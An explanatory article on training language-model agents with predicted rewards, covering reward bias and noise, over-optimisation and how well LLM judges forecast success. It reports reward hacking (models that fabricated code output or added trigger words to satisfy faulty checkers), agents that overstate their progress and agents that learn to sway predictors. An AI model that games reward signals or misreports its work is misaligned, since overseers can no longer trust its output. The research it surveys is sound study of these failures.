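# Rewarding language-model agents with predicted rather than observed outcomes

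## What it means to reward a predicted outcome

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task and receives a number called the reward. A training program then adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers use this method to train *language-model agents*, which are programs built around a large language model that carry out work over many steps, such as answering customers or repairing software. The reward usually depends on something that can be checked by the end of the attempt, such as whether an answer matches the known solution. But many results arrive weeks or months later, or are too expensive to obtain for every attempt. In those cases, developers can reward the agent based on a prediction of the result. An *outcome predictor* is any model whose estimate of a result serves as the reward before, or instead of, the *observed outcome*, which is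 the actual result.

Suppose a software company trains an agent to handle support requests. The company ultimately wants the customer to renew a subscription, but the customer will not decide until 90 days after the conversation. Any reward given on the day of the conversation therefore has to be based on something other than the observed outcome.

### How an agent learns from rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, defines a *policy* as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. The book's simplest example is a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching at random and, over many episodes, learns to heat the room when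 it is cold. For the support agent, the state is the conversation so far and whatever the company's systems have returned, an action is a message to the customer or an operation such as issuing a refund, and the policy is the agent itself. One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*.

A single reward means little on its own. A 60% chance of renewal may be a fine result with a furious customer and a poor one with a contented customer. Developers therefore often sample a group of rollouts for the same task and compare them with one another. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), who train agents to do machine-learning research, describe the most common method of this kind, group-relative policy optimisation. Each of the *n* rollouts in a group gets a reward *r*, and its *advantage* is that reward minus the group's average:

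$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Here is an invented group of rollouts for a customer whom the company charged twice. The reward is the predicted chance that the customer renews, which averages 0.60 across the group.

| What the agent does | Predicted chance of renewal | Advantage |
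|---|---|---|
| Refunds the charge and corrects the billing setting | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Refunds the charge | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Sends a link to the help pages | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Insists that the charge is correct | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Advantages are calculated the same way whether the rewards are predicted or observed, so an existing training program can use a predictor without other changes. Any errors in the predictions carry over into the advantages.

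### Delay and cost

Each update changes the policy, so the next one normally needs fresh rollouts from the new policy. If the company waited 90 days for the renewals each time, a run of 100 updates would take almost 25 years. A predictor can score all four replies in the table above within seconds, whereas the company could observe the outcome of only one, because a real customer receives only one reply.

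Observing real outcomes can require too much computation even when each one arrives quickly. Yang and colleagues point out that generating an agent's text in bulk is efficient because many rollouts can share the same processors. But each candidate program needs its own isolated environment, has to load the data and has to train models, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of attempts. They therefore had a language model predict each program's score, and ran the programs for only about a tenth of the groups. The rollouts in those groups, called *anchors*, have both a predicted and an observed outcome, which the developers used to correct the predictor during training. With this method, training ran three to four times faster.

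The method requires outcomes that can be predicted from the work itself. Yang and colleagues describe a task that doesn't qualify, because its result depends on randomness that can't be seen in the solution. Whether a customer renews also depends partly on things the work doesn't show. A customer may leave because of a budget cut or a competitor's discount, neither of which appears in the transcript of a support conversation, so even an excellent predictor could only estimate the probability of renewal.

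### Four kinds of predictor

Some predictors, called *process reward models*, score the agent's work step by step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes models that estimate whether a step is correct from models that estimate whether the attempt will eventually succeed from that step onward. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents need the second kind, because their actions often aren't clearly right or wrong. An agent browsing the web can undo a bad click with the back button, and it may have to leave the page it wants to comment on in order to log in. To estimate the chance of eventual success, developers restart the agent several times from the same point and see how the continuations end, a method called *Monte Carlo estimation*. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways to label the step, by the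 share of continuations that succeed or by whether any of them does. If six out of eight succeed, the step gets 0.75 under the first rule and 1 under the second. A model then learns to predict these labels for new steps. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that restarting is difficult for agents, since some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, can't be undone. The support agent's continuations also end with the conversation, 90 days before the outcome is known, so another predictor would have to decide which of them count as successes.

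A *generative verifier* is a language model that writes out its reasoning about a piece of work, then gives a verdict or score. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt for such a judge, which instructs the model to compare two answers for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, explain itself briefly, and name the better answer or declare a tie. This prompt produces an opinion about quality. To get a forecast, the company would have to instruct the model to read a transcript and estimate the probability that the customer renews within 90 days. A verifier is attractive for a new product because it needs no archive of past renewals, but without that data, nothing in how it is built ties its estimates to what this company's customers do.

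If the company does have an archive, it can fit a model to past results, modeled on what Lambert calls an outcome reward model. Each past conversation is labeled 1 if the customer renewed and 0 if not, and the model learns to output a probability of renewal, *p*, that fits the labels. For a customer who renewed, the training penalty is −log *p*, or about 0.1 if the model gave 90% and 2.3 if it gave 10%. The model is therefore fitted to real outcomes, but only those that followed past conversations. If large accounts tend to have long conversations and also tend to renew, the model may learn that length predicts renewal. That inference is reasonable for the archive, but an agent trained on the model's predictions could learn to prolong conversations.

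The remaining approach is to simulate what happens next. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys *text world models*, which take a situation and a proposed action and predict the webpage, terminal output or user reply that would follow. It distinguishes models of the external environment from models of the human user. Yang and colleagues' predicted program scores belong to the first category. For the support agent, a language model would play the customer. It would receive a description of the account, answer the agent's messages and then decide whether to renew. Such a *simulated user* can hold thousands of conversations in a day, but its decision is still a prediction, and its accuracy depends on how closely the simulated customer resembles real ones.

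### Forecasts, preferences and checks

Developers often have several numbers available at the end of a rollout, and these measure different things. A *checkable reward* is based on a test of the present state of things. For the support agent, a query to the billing system can confirm that the refund went through. A unit test is similar, since it runs a piece of code and compares the output with the expected one. A satisfaction rating is a *preference score*, which measures how good the work looks now. Lambert sums up an ordinary preference model with the question "How good is this whole answer?" and an outcome reward model with "Does this answer end up correct?"

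A forecast that a customer will renew can be checked against what the customer later does. If the predictor gave an 80% chance of renewal and the customer left, that one miss proves little. Over a thousand conversations rated at 80%, however, the company can check whether about 800 led to renewals, which is the idea behind *calibration*. A satisfaction rating can't be checked this way, because a customer may have been delighted on the day and still have cancelled in the third month.

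People's ratings can contain a forecast even when nobody asked for one. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about chatbots that give advice. Someone who rates shopping advice before using the product has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the guess is based mostly on what the chatbot said. The paper reports a test with 200 people in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to learn the products' features from a chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. One version of the chatbot had been trained on immediate ratings from a simulated shopper. People gave it 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 in hindsight, and the regret rate was 64%. The other version had been trained on ratings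 that the simulated shopper gave after seeing a simulated result of the purchase. People gave it 3.69 at first and 3.71 in hindsight, and the regret rate was 23%. The immediate ratings were nearly equal, so a developer who saw only those would have had no reason to prefer the second version.

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, care about predicted rewards because predictions let developers train agents for results that occur after the rollout ends. This could favour advice that serves people well over advice that merely pleases them. But an agent may also learn to influence the prediction without improving the result.

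### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Even in software, where tests are easy to run and their results are facts, the maintainers who decide which changes go into a project often reject code that passes. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades fixes for real software issues with automated tests. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this baseline, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The agents had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest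 model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure describes the agents of 2024 and 2025 under rather strict conditions.

The reasons for rejection matter more here than the rate. In some cases the change did not really resolve the issue or it broke other code, so the tests were an incomplete check of whether the code worked. In others the code worked, but the maintainers objected to its quality or style, which the tests did not measure. Whether a test result is a check or a forecast therefore depends on what the developer wants. If the goal is code that produces certain outputs, passing the tests is the goal or close to it. But a developer who wants code that maintainers will accept, and who rewards passing tests, is already using an outcome predictor, and a fairly weak one.

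Tests can also reject correct fixes. OpenAI notes that tests taken from accepted changes can be too strict, because their writers meant to validate one particular solution. METR looked for such cases in a sample of 27 issues and found one where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

Some reasons for rejection do not appear in the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected changes by AI agents and found failing builds or tests in 17% of them. Others duplicated work someone had already submitted, or added features the project did not want. A predictor that receives only the code cannot detect the duplication.

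Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to get closer to the maintainers' decision. Their benchmark, from the AI company Cognition, has maintainers write down what would make them accept a change to their own project. Tests check behaviour, automatic checks limit how much of the project a change can touch, and a language model grades qualities such as readability. A change fails if it misses any requirement that the maintainer would insist on. In one task, the agent had to route all warnings through a new function. One model's solution printed exactly the right text but failed because it sent only the first line of each long warning through the function. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the benchmark as testing whether a change is good enough to merge into the project. But the grade is a forecast of that decision, based on checks and a generative verifier,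 because no maintainer rules on the individual change.

The reviewer's decision is itself an imperfect outcome. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had once accepted, so any verdict partly reflects the reviewer's taste or mood. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied changes in which AI agents tried to make software faster, and found no association between including a test and getting the change accepted. In most of the accepted fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they gave no evidence of a speed-up. A developer who wants faster software would have to measure the speed. Renewals are also an imperfect measure of good support, since some customers renew because switching is too much trouble.

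## How errors in a predicted reward reach the agent

Suppose a company's predictor scores the same support conversation a hundred times. The scores will vary from one attempt to the next, and their average may also be too high or too low. Yang and colleagues separate these errors by writing the predicted reward for a rollout τ as

$$\hat r(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau)$$

Here *r* is a rollout's true reward. The *bias* *b* is the gap between the average prediction for that rollout and *r*, so averaging more predictions does not remove it. The *noise* ξ is the rest of the prediction error, which averages zero. If the outcome depends partly on luck, as a renewal does, *r* can stand for the expected outcome given everything in the rollout. An unbiased predictor could then give a steadier reward than the outcome itself, because it would leave out chance events such as a cut to the customer's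 budget.

### Errors within a group

The agent learns from advantages, so what matters is how much of each error remains after the training program subtracts the group's average:

$$\hat A_i = A_i + (b_i - \bar b) + (\xi_i - \bar \xi)$$

The bars mark averages over the group. If the bias *b* is the same for every rollout, it equals its average and the term disappears. Here are four rollouts of the same task, scored by two faulty predictors.

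| True reward | True advantage | Advantage if all four scores are 0.2 too high | Advantage if only the first score is 0.5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.075 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.225 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.025 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.175 |

The first predictor overestimates the reward of every rollout and does no harm. The second adds 0.5 to the reward of the worst rollout because that rollout's report is polished, so training reinforces the worst work and discourages the second best. But the second predictor has the smaller average error, 0.125 compared with 0.2, so a developer who used average error to choose between them would choose the wrong one.

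A predictor can be well calibrated and still give the agent nothing to learn from. For example, if 60% of similar customers renew, a predictor that gives every reply to a customer the same 0.6 is well calibrated, but all the advantages are zero. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that training is slow when rewards vary little across the policy's outputs, however accurate the reward model is. Since different policies produce different outputs, a reward model that works well for one language model can work poorly for another.

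Many training programs also divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation, a step that Yang and colleagues leave out. An error shared by every reply in the group still cancels, but the division enlarges the differences that remain. If four replies are equally good, noise alone can produce advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

### The error floor

For each rollout, the training program computes how to change the model's parameters to make that rollout more likely. It multiplies this change by the rollout's advantage and averages the results over the group. The average estimates the *policy gradient*, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Let *M* be the largest possible size of the change computed for a rollout before it is multiplied by the advantage, *B* the largest bias, σ the largest standard deviation of the noise and *n* the group size.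 Yang and colleagues show that noise adds a random error to the update, with an average of zero and an expected squared size of at most 4*M*²σ²/*n*. Larger groups reduce this error, and over many updates the errors tend to cancel. Bias adds an error of up to 2*MB*, which larger groups don't reduce and which need not cancel over time.

Their convergence theorem follows these pushes through *T* updates of step size γ. It bounds the gap between the best achievable expected reward, *J*\*, and the expected reward after training:

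$$J^* - \mathbb{E}[J(\theta_T)] \le \left(1-\frac{\gamma\mu}{4}\right)^{T}\Delta_0 + \frac{32M^2B^2}{\mu} + \frac{4L\gamma}{\mu}V$$

Δ₀ is the gap at the start, and *V* is the variance of the updates, including the part that noise adds. The constants *L* and μ describe how expected reward changes with the parameters. The first term shrinks as training continues. A developer can reduce the last term by taking smaller steps, but this slows progress. The middle term, the *error floor*, doesn't contain *T* or γ, so longer training and smaller steps won't reduce it. It grows with the square of the bias, so halving *B* cuts it to a quarter. In the training runs, too, correcting the bias helped more than reducing the noise.

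The floor in the theorem is the largest gap that a bias of a given size could leave, so a positive floor does not prove that a gap must remain. For example, the generous predictor in the table has a *B* of 0.2 and therefore a positive floor, but training on its scores is identical to training on the true rewards.

### Doubtful assumptions

The theorem assumes that expected reward changes smoothly with the parameters, and *L* measures how smoothly. It also assumes *gradient domination*, meaning that the squared slope is always at least 2μ times the remaining gap to the best score. A policy far from the best score must therefore be on a steep slope. This is hard to believe for language models, because an agent that almost never completes a task gets almost the same reward every time, so the slope is nearly zero where the gap is largest.

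In a toy policy, a single parameter sets the chance of success, *s*, through the logistic function, so the slope is *s*(1 − *s*) and the gap is 1 − *s*. If the agent starts with a 1% chance of success, μ can be at most about 0.00005. With *M* equal to 1, the floor is about 650,000 times *B*². Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so any bias above roughly 0.001 makes the bound too loose to be informative. In the extreme case, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) points out that training can never reinforce a correct solution that the policy has no chance of producing, even with perfect rewards.

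Another difficulty is that the floor depends on the square of *M*, which can grow with a rollout's length because the rollout's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens. Yang and colleagues let their agents write up to 4,096 tokens in each of four turns. The theorem also leaves out the penalty in their runs for moving away from the starting policy. It explains why bias and noise behave differently, but a developer could not use it to calculate the floor for a real agent.

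A second theorem covers training with anchors, the rollouts that also have an observed outcome. It concludes that correcting the predictor shrinks the floor towards zero, under the stronger assumption that the bias depends only on the true reward and never reverses the order of two rollouts. A predictor that squeezes all its scores towards the middle satisfies this assumption. The polished report example violates it, because work worth 0.2 scores 0.7 while work worth 0.4 scores 0.4. The correction uses only the predicted score, so it cannot distinguish a 0.7 for polish from a 0.7 for good work.

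### Errors that an agent can learn to cause

Suppose a pass-or-fail checker wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 30% of correct ones, at random. Incorrect answers then receive an average reward of 0.2 and correct ones 0.7, so the difference is 0.5 instead of 1. Rad and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of group-relative training, that the sign of this difference determines the outcome of training. If it is positive, the policy reaches the same final accuracy as with perfect rewards, but more slowly. If it is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if it is negative, the policy gets worse. By Yang and colleagues' definition, these random errors include a bias, since correct answers receive 0.7 on average instead of 1. Here the bias only slows training, because correct answers still receive a higher average reward than incorrect ones.

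Experiments partly support the theory's prediction that random errors only slow learning. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty checkers. In one, a model whose rewards were reversed on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, against 76% with correct rewards. But another model collapsed when 30% were reversed. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) offers one reason why random errors can also lower the final result. If training includes a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the errors weaken the reward signal relative to the penalty, and the policy settles at a worse point.

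Rad and colleagues' result also requires all incorrect answers to have the same chance of being misjudged, and likewise all correct answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that depend on something the model can control. They trained two small models to add and subtract long decimals and planted mistakes in the checker. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but their accuracy levelled off too low. Another version accepted any answer containing "python". The models began writing code they could not run, then made up its output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

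Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by averaging the true advantages of all answers that contain the trigger. If the trigger is common at the start and tends to accompany bad answers, rewarding it makes the model worse. If it tends to accompany good ones, accuracy rises for a while and then stalls, because every answer eventually gets the full reward. Rare triggers that accompany bad answers tend to disappear. In the table above, the only polished report has a true advantage of −0.3, so polish would be a harmful trigger if it were common.

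A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the result of training. Training stalled when a checker accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer. When the researchers limited its mistakes to one side, the checker made fewer errors at first, but the outcome was worse. Wrongly rejecting good work did less damage. One checker rejected every answer in English, and one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. The researchers planted these errors in a simple task, so the experiments show what can happen but not how often it happens with real predictors.

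An error rate can also change because the agent changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. This comparison is between different models, and they note that nobody has yet directly measured how often this problem arises during training.

### Why more reasoning adds no evidence

Having the predictor reason for longer or simulate the work in detail can reduce errors only up to a limit, as Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*. Their model reads a task and several candidate programs, predicts what would happen if each one ran, and picks one. Suppose that, given everything the model can read, program A has a 70% chance of being better than program B. Always choosing A is right 70% of the time, and no mixture of choices can beat that. If the model's simulations lead it to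 choose A nine times in ten, for example, it is right in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cases.

The proof assumes that, once the inputs are fixed, the predicted run and any randomness in the choice are independent of what really happens. This assumption holds for any size of model and any amount of reasoning. It fails if the procedure gathers new evidence, for example by training a candidate program on a small part of the data. Lee and colleagues count such training as running the program.

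The ceiling is what the best possible use of the inputs would achieve, and a real model may fall far below it. Lee and colleagues accept that reasoning may help such a model get closer. For example, a bug may be identifiable from the code alone but hard to spot without working through the code line by line. More information can raise the ceiling itself. The account's payment history, for instance, might improve a forecast of renewal in a way that rereading the conversation could not.

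The ceiling also doesn't rule out good training. A predictor that can't predict the winner with certainty could still give the exact expected reward of every rollout, and so have zero bias. But the probability of winning differs from expected reward. Lee and colleagues give the example of one program that always scores 0.6 and another that scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise scores 0. The second wins more often, but its average score is only about 0.31. An agent rewarded for its predicted chance of winning could therefore learn to take risks that lower its average score.

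Simulating the run can even make the choice worse. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which each program produces a log of eleven yes-or-no entries. The first records success and the other ten are irrelevant. Program A succeeds 80% of the time, and each of its irrelevant entries is "yes" 10% of the time. For program B the figures are 30% and 90%. The world model uses a single rate of "yes" for all eleven entries of a program. The best fit is (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11, or 0.16, for A and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11, or 0.85, for B, so the model picks the worse program every time and loses 0.5 in expected reward. The same model fitted only to the success entry would choose correctly.

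This model is deliberately crude, and a second rate for the irrelevant entries would fix the error. Still, the error is realistic, since a real log may have thousands of lines about progress and one line with the final score. In a simulation, the guaranteed limit on the error also grows with every stage. If each stage can be off by up to 2%, the limit after 20 stages is 40%, plus any error in scoring the result. The actual error may grow more slowly.

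### Over-optimisation

As training continues, the agent produces more of whatever the predictor scores highly, including work that it scores too highly. *Over-optimisation* is training that raises the predicted reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in a classic paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller ones on its judgements. They then optimised against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n*, which means sampling *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward. The true reward, as scored by the large model, rose at first and later fell.

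They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the optimised policy's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. With *d* as its square root, these curves fitted the gain in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they erode. For best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more data gave better results. Adding a penalty on the divergence had about the same effect as stopping earlier.

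Independent noise does not explain the fall in true reward. If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any predicted gain is real, however hard the developer optimises. Lee and colleagues use a similar model to show how inefficient noise can make selection. A judge that picks the better of two programs 61.5% of the time needs 907 candidates to achieve the same gain as a judge that is right 79.4% of the time and has eight candidates. But in both models, choosing a higher predicted reward never lowers the expected true reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that their falling curves came either from less well-behaved noise or from another kind of error. The "python" checker is an example of the second.

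*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy on preferences without a separate reward model. More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer for an idealised case in which the rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. With *M* comparisons between answers and a limit *K* on the KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

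$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Beyond a divergence of about log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, the data can't support further gains and the developer risks over-optimising. The logarithm makes this limit severe, since increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about 40%.

They tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true reward and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to predict it. The best true reward followed √log *M* closely. But for the smallest reward model, plain log *M* fitted almost as well, so the experiments support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed policy without training one, so the formula remains untested for agents that learn over many updates.

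The theory also assumes that the developer collects all the comparisons in advance, so gathering data during training might work better, but only if the data arrives quickly enough. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly updated a reward model to match the scores of a stronger expert model. Each update brought the two back into agreement, but the policy over-optimised each new version within 200 training steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was significantly more robust.

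## How well judges forecast whether an agent's work will succeed

The quickest way to get a predicted reward is to show an existing language model an agent's work and ask for the probability that it succeeds. Researchers have compared these estimates with actual results for software agents, simulated support agents and players of text games. The estimates are usually too high and often only weakly distinguish successes from failures.

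### Calibration and ranking

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. It sorts *n* forecasts into bins, usually ten, so that forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8 share a bin. For each bin *m*, it takes the gap between the average forecast and the share of successes, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts *n*ₘ in each bin:

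$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\right|$$

Researchers usually report ranking accuracy as the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and both calibration and ranking affect the score. If an attempt has a 70% chance of success, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while a forecast of 1 has 0.30. Forecasting the true probability always gives the lowest expected score, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*.

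Here are two invented sets of forecasts for four attempts at the same task.

| | Result | Flat forecasts | Inflated forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | Success | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Attempt 2 | Success | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Attempt 3 | Failure | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Attempt 4 | Failure | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0.45 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The flat forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but all their advantages are zero. The inflated forecasts add up to almost twice the actual number of successes and still rank the attempts perfectly. If the training program divides by the group's standard deviation, the inflated forecasts produce advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, compared with +1, +1, −1 and −1 from the real results. A developer who chose by ECE or Brier score would pick the flat forecasts.

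A probability of success can refer to different things. When a judge grades finished work, the result is already settled but the judge can't see it, for example because it can't run the tests on the code. When a judge makes a forecast mid-rollout, the result also depends on what the agent does next. When it forecasts a later event, such as a renewal, the result also depends on what other people do. A judge that is good at one of these tasks may not be good at the others.

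### Grading finished work

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on a simulated support desk that handles refunds. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each, so every label was exact. Some faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. For example, an agent that refunds a customer without checking eligibility may send the same message as one that checks.

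A judge with 14 billion parameters that received only the request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the correct ones. When a fault left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged the faulty runs no more often than the correct runs they came from. When the same model received every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the correct runs. It still missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi had inserted into replies.

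A smaller judge flagged nearly all the runs as faulty, including every correct one. Its expected calibration error (lower is better) was still 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the judge that was given only the reply. Three quarters of the runs were faulty, so a judge that labels every run faulty is right 75% of the time and can look fairly well calibrated.

The judges did much worse on real software work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large code changes. A second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success before the work started and after it was finished. It could read the project but couldn't run any code. In another version, the agent had to look for bugs in the finished code before giving its estimate.

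| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after a search for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

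With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance, and the rankings of finished work are hard to distinguish from guessing. Still, a judge that can read the finished code has more information than one that reads only the task, so it should rank at least as well. It apparently didn't, which suggests that these models could rank much better with the information they have. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code distracts the judge from the difficulty of the task. For a one-line fix that failed, the ordinary reviewer had predicted an 85% chance of success, while the reviewer that searched for bugs predicted 25% after finding that another part of the program would drop the new data.

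Combining several judges may not help much if they share a bias. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models forecast whether each attempt would succeed before the work started. They agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were right. Mohammadi also found no measurable gain from a majority vote over three verdicts by the same model.

### Forecasting before and during the work

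Newer models are also overconfident before they begin a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on tasks done by typing commands into a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

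Models' estimates of whether they will succeed don't reliably improve as they work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for a new estimate after every action on 499 software tasks. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so as it worked. Only four were significantly better at ranking their attempts by chance of success after finishing than after the first action. The Claude Sonnet models quickly raised their estimates on tasks they would go on to complete, which improved the ranking. But they also slowly raised their estimates on tasks they would fail, and the improvement disappeared.

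Kaddour and colleagues found nearly the opposite for Claude Opus 4.5, whose average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters. The estimates fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and 38 points on those that failed, so the drop was not a sign that the model had recognised its failures. The two studies used different models and different questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to look for signs of confusion. The wording of the question may therefore affect the estimate as much as the quality of the work does.

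Research agents can also be optimistic without evidence. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to improve a reinforcement-learning method and wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. The same agent had made several such predictions after changing its code or launching a job, without first testing whether the change worked. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often agents make such predictions.

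### Comparing attempts at the same task

The AUROCs in the two software studies come from comparing attempts at different tasks. A judge can do well on this measure by recognising which tasks are hard, even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. But group-relative training compares attempts at the same task. In the extreme case, an estimate made before the work begins is the same for every rollout in the group, so it gives no learning signal, however well it ranks the tasks.

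Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, measured separately how well an agent's forecasts rank different tasks and how well they rank attempts at the same task. A language model with 7 billion parameters played ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and estimated its chance of success at every step. Over the first three steps, its estimates ranked different tasks with an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC for distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task was only 0.61. This second figure is imprecise (95% interval 0.52 to 0.70) because only 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts.

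Comparisons across steps can be misleading too. Failed attempts at ALFWorld last longer than successful ones, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. A rule that used only the step number ranked the steps better than the model's own estimates did. Developers testing a mid-rollout predictor should therefore compare attempts at the same step of the same task.

### Correcting the estimates

If a judge is overconfident but ranks attempts well, a developer with some observed outcomes can easily correct its scores. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve that converts each original estimate into a probability. Kaddour and colleagues found that it cut the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished code from 0.42 to 0.01. But the curve only rises, so it keeps the attempts in the same order. The AUROC therefore stays at 0.58, which means the corrected judge can still barely distinguish good code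 from bad.

Better ranking requires new information or better use of what the judge already has. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) used the probabilities that an agent assigns to its own words while it works. They turned these into 48 features of the whole attempt, such as how the probabilities change between steps and how much they vary within a step. They trained a simple linear model on past attempts to predict success from these features.

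On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, this model had an ECE of 0.03, against 0.66 for the agent's stated confidence. The AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. On GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.71, so the features can improve ranking as well as calibration. Another language model labeled which attempts succeeded, and it agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time.

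These features may become less informative once training changes the agent, so a predictor fitted to one version could fail on a later one. Hathidara tested a related measure, the agent's average uncertainty about its next word. Before training, this measure predicted success better than the agent's stated confidence did in all three test environments. Hathidara then used recorded attempts to train the agent to state its confidence more accurately. The agent's uncertainty about its next word fell about sixfold, and in two of the environments this measure then predicted success worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43.

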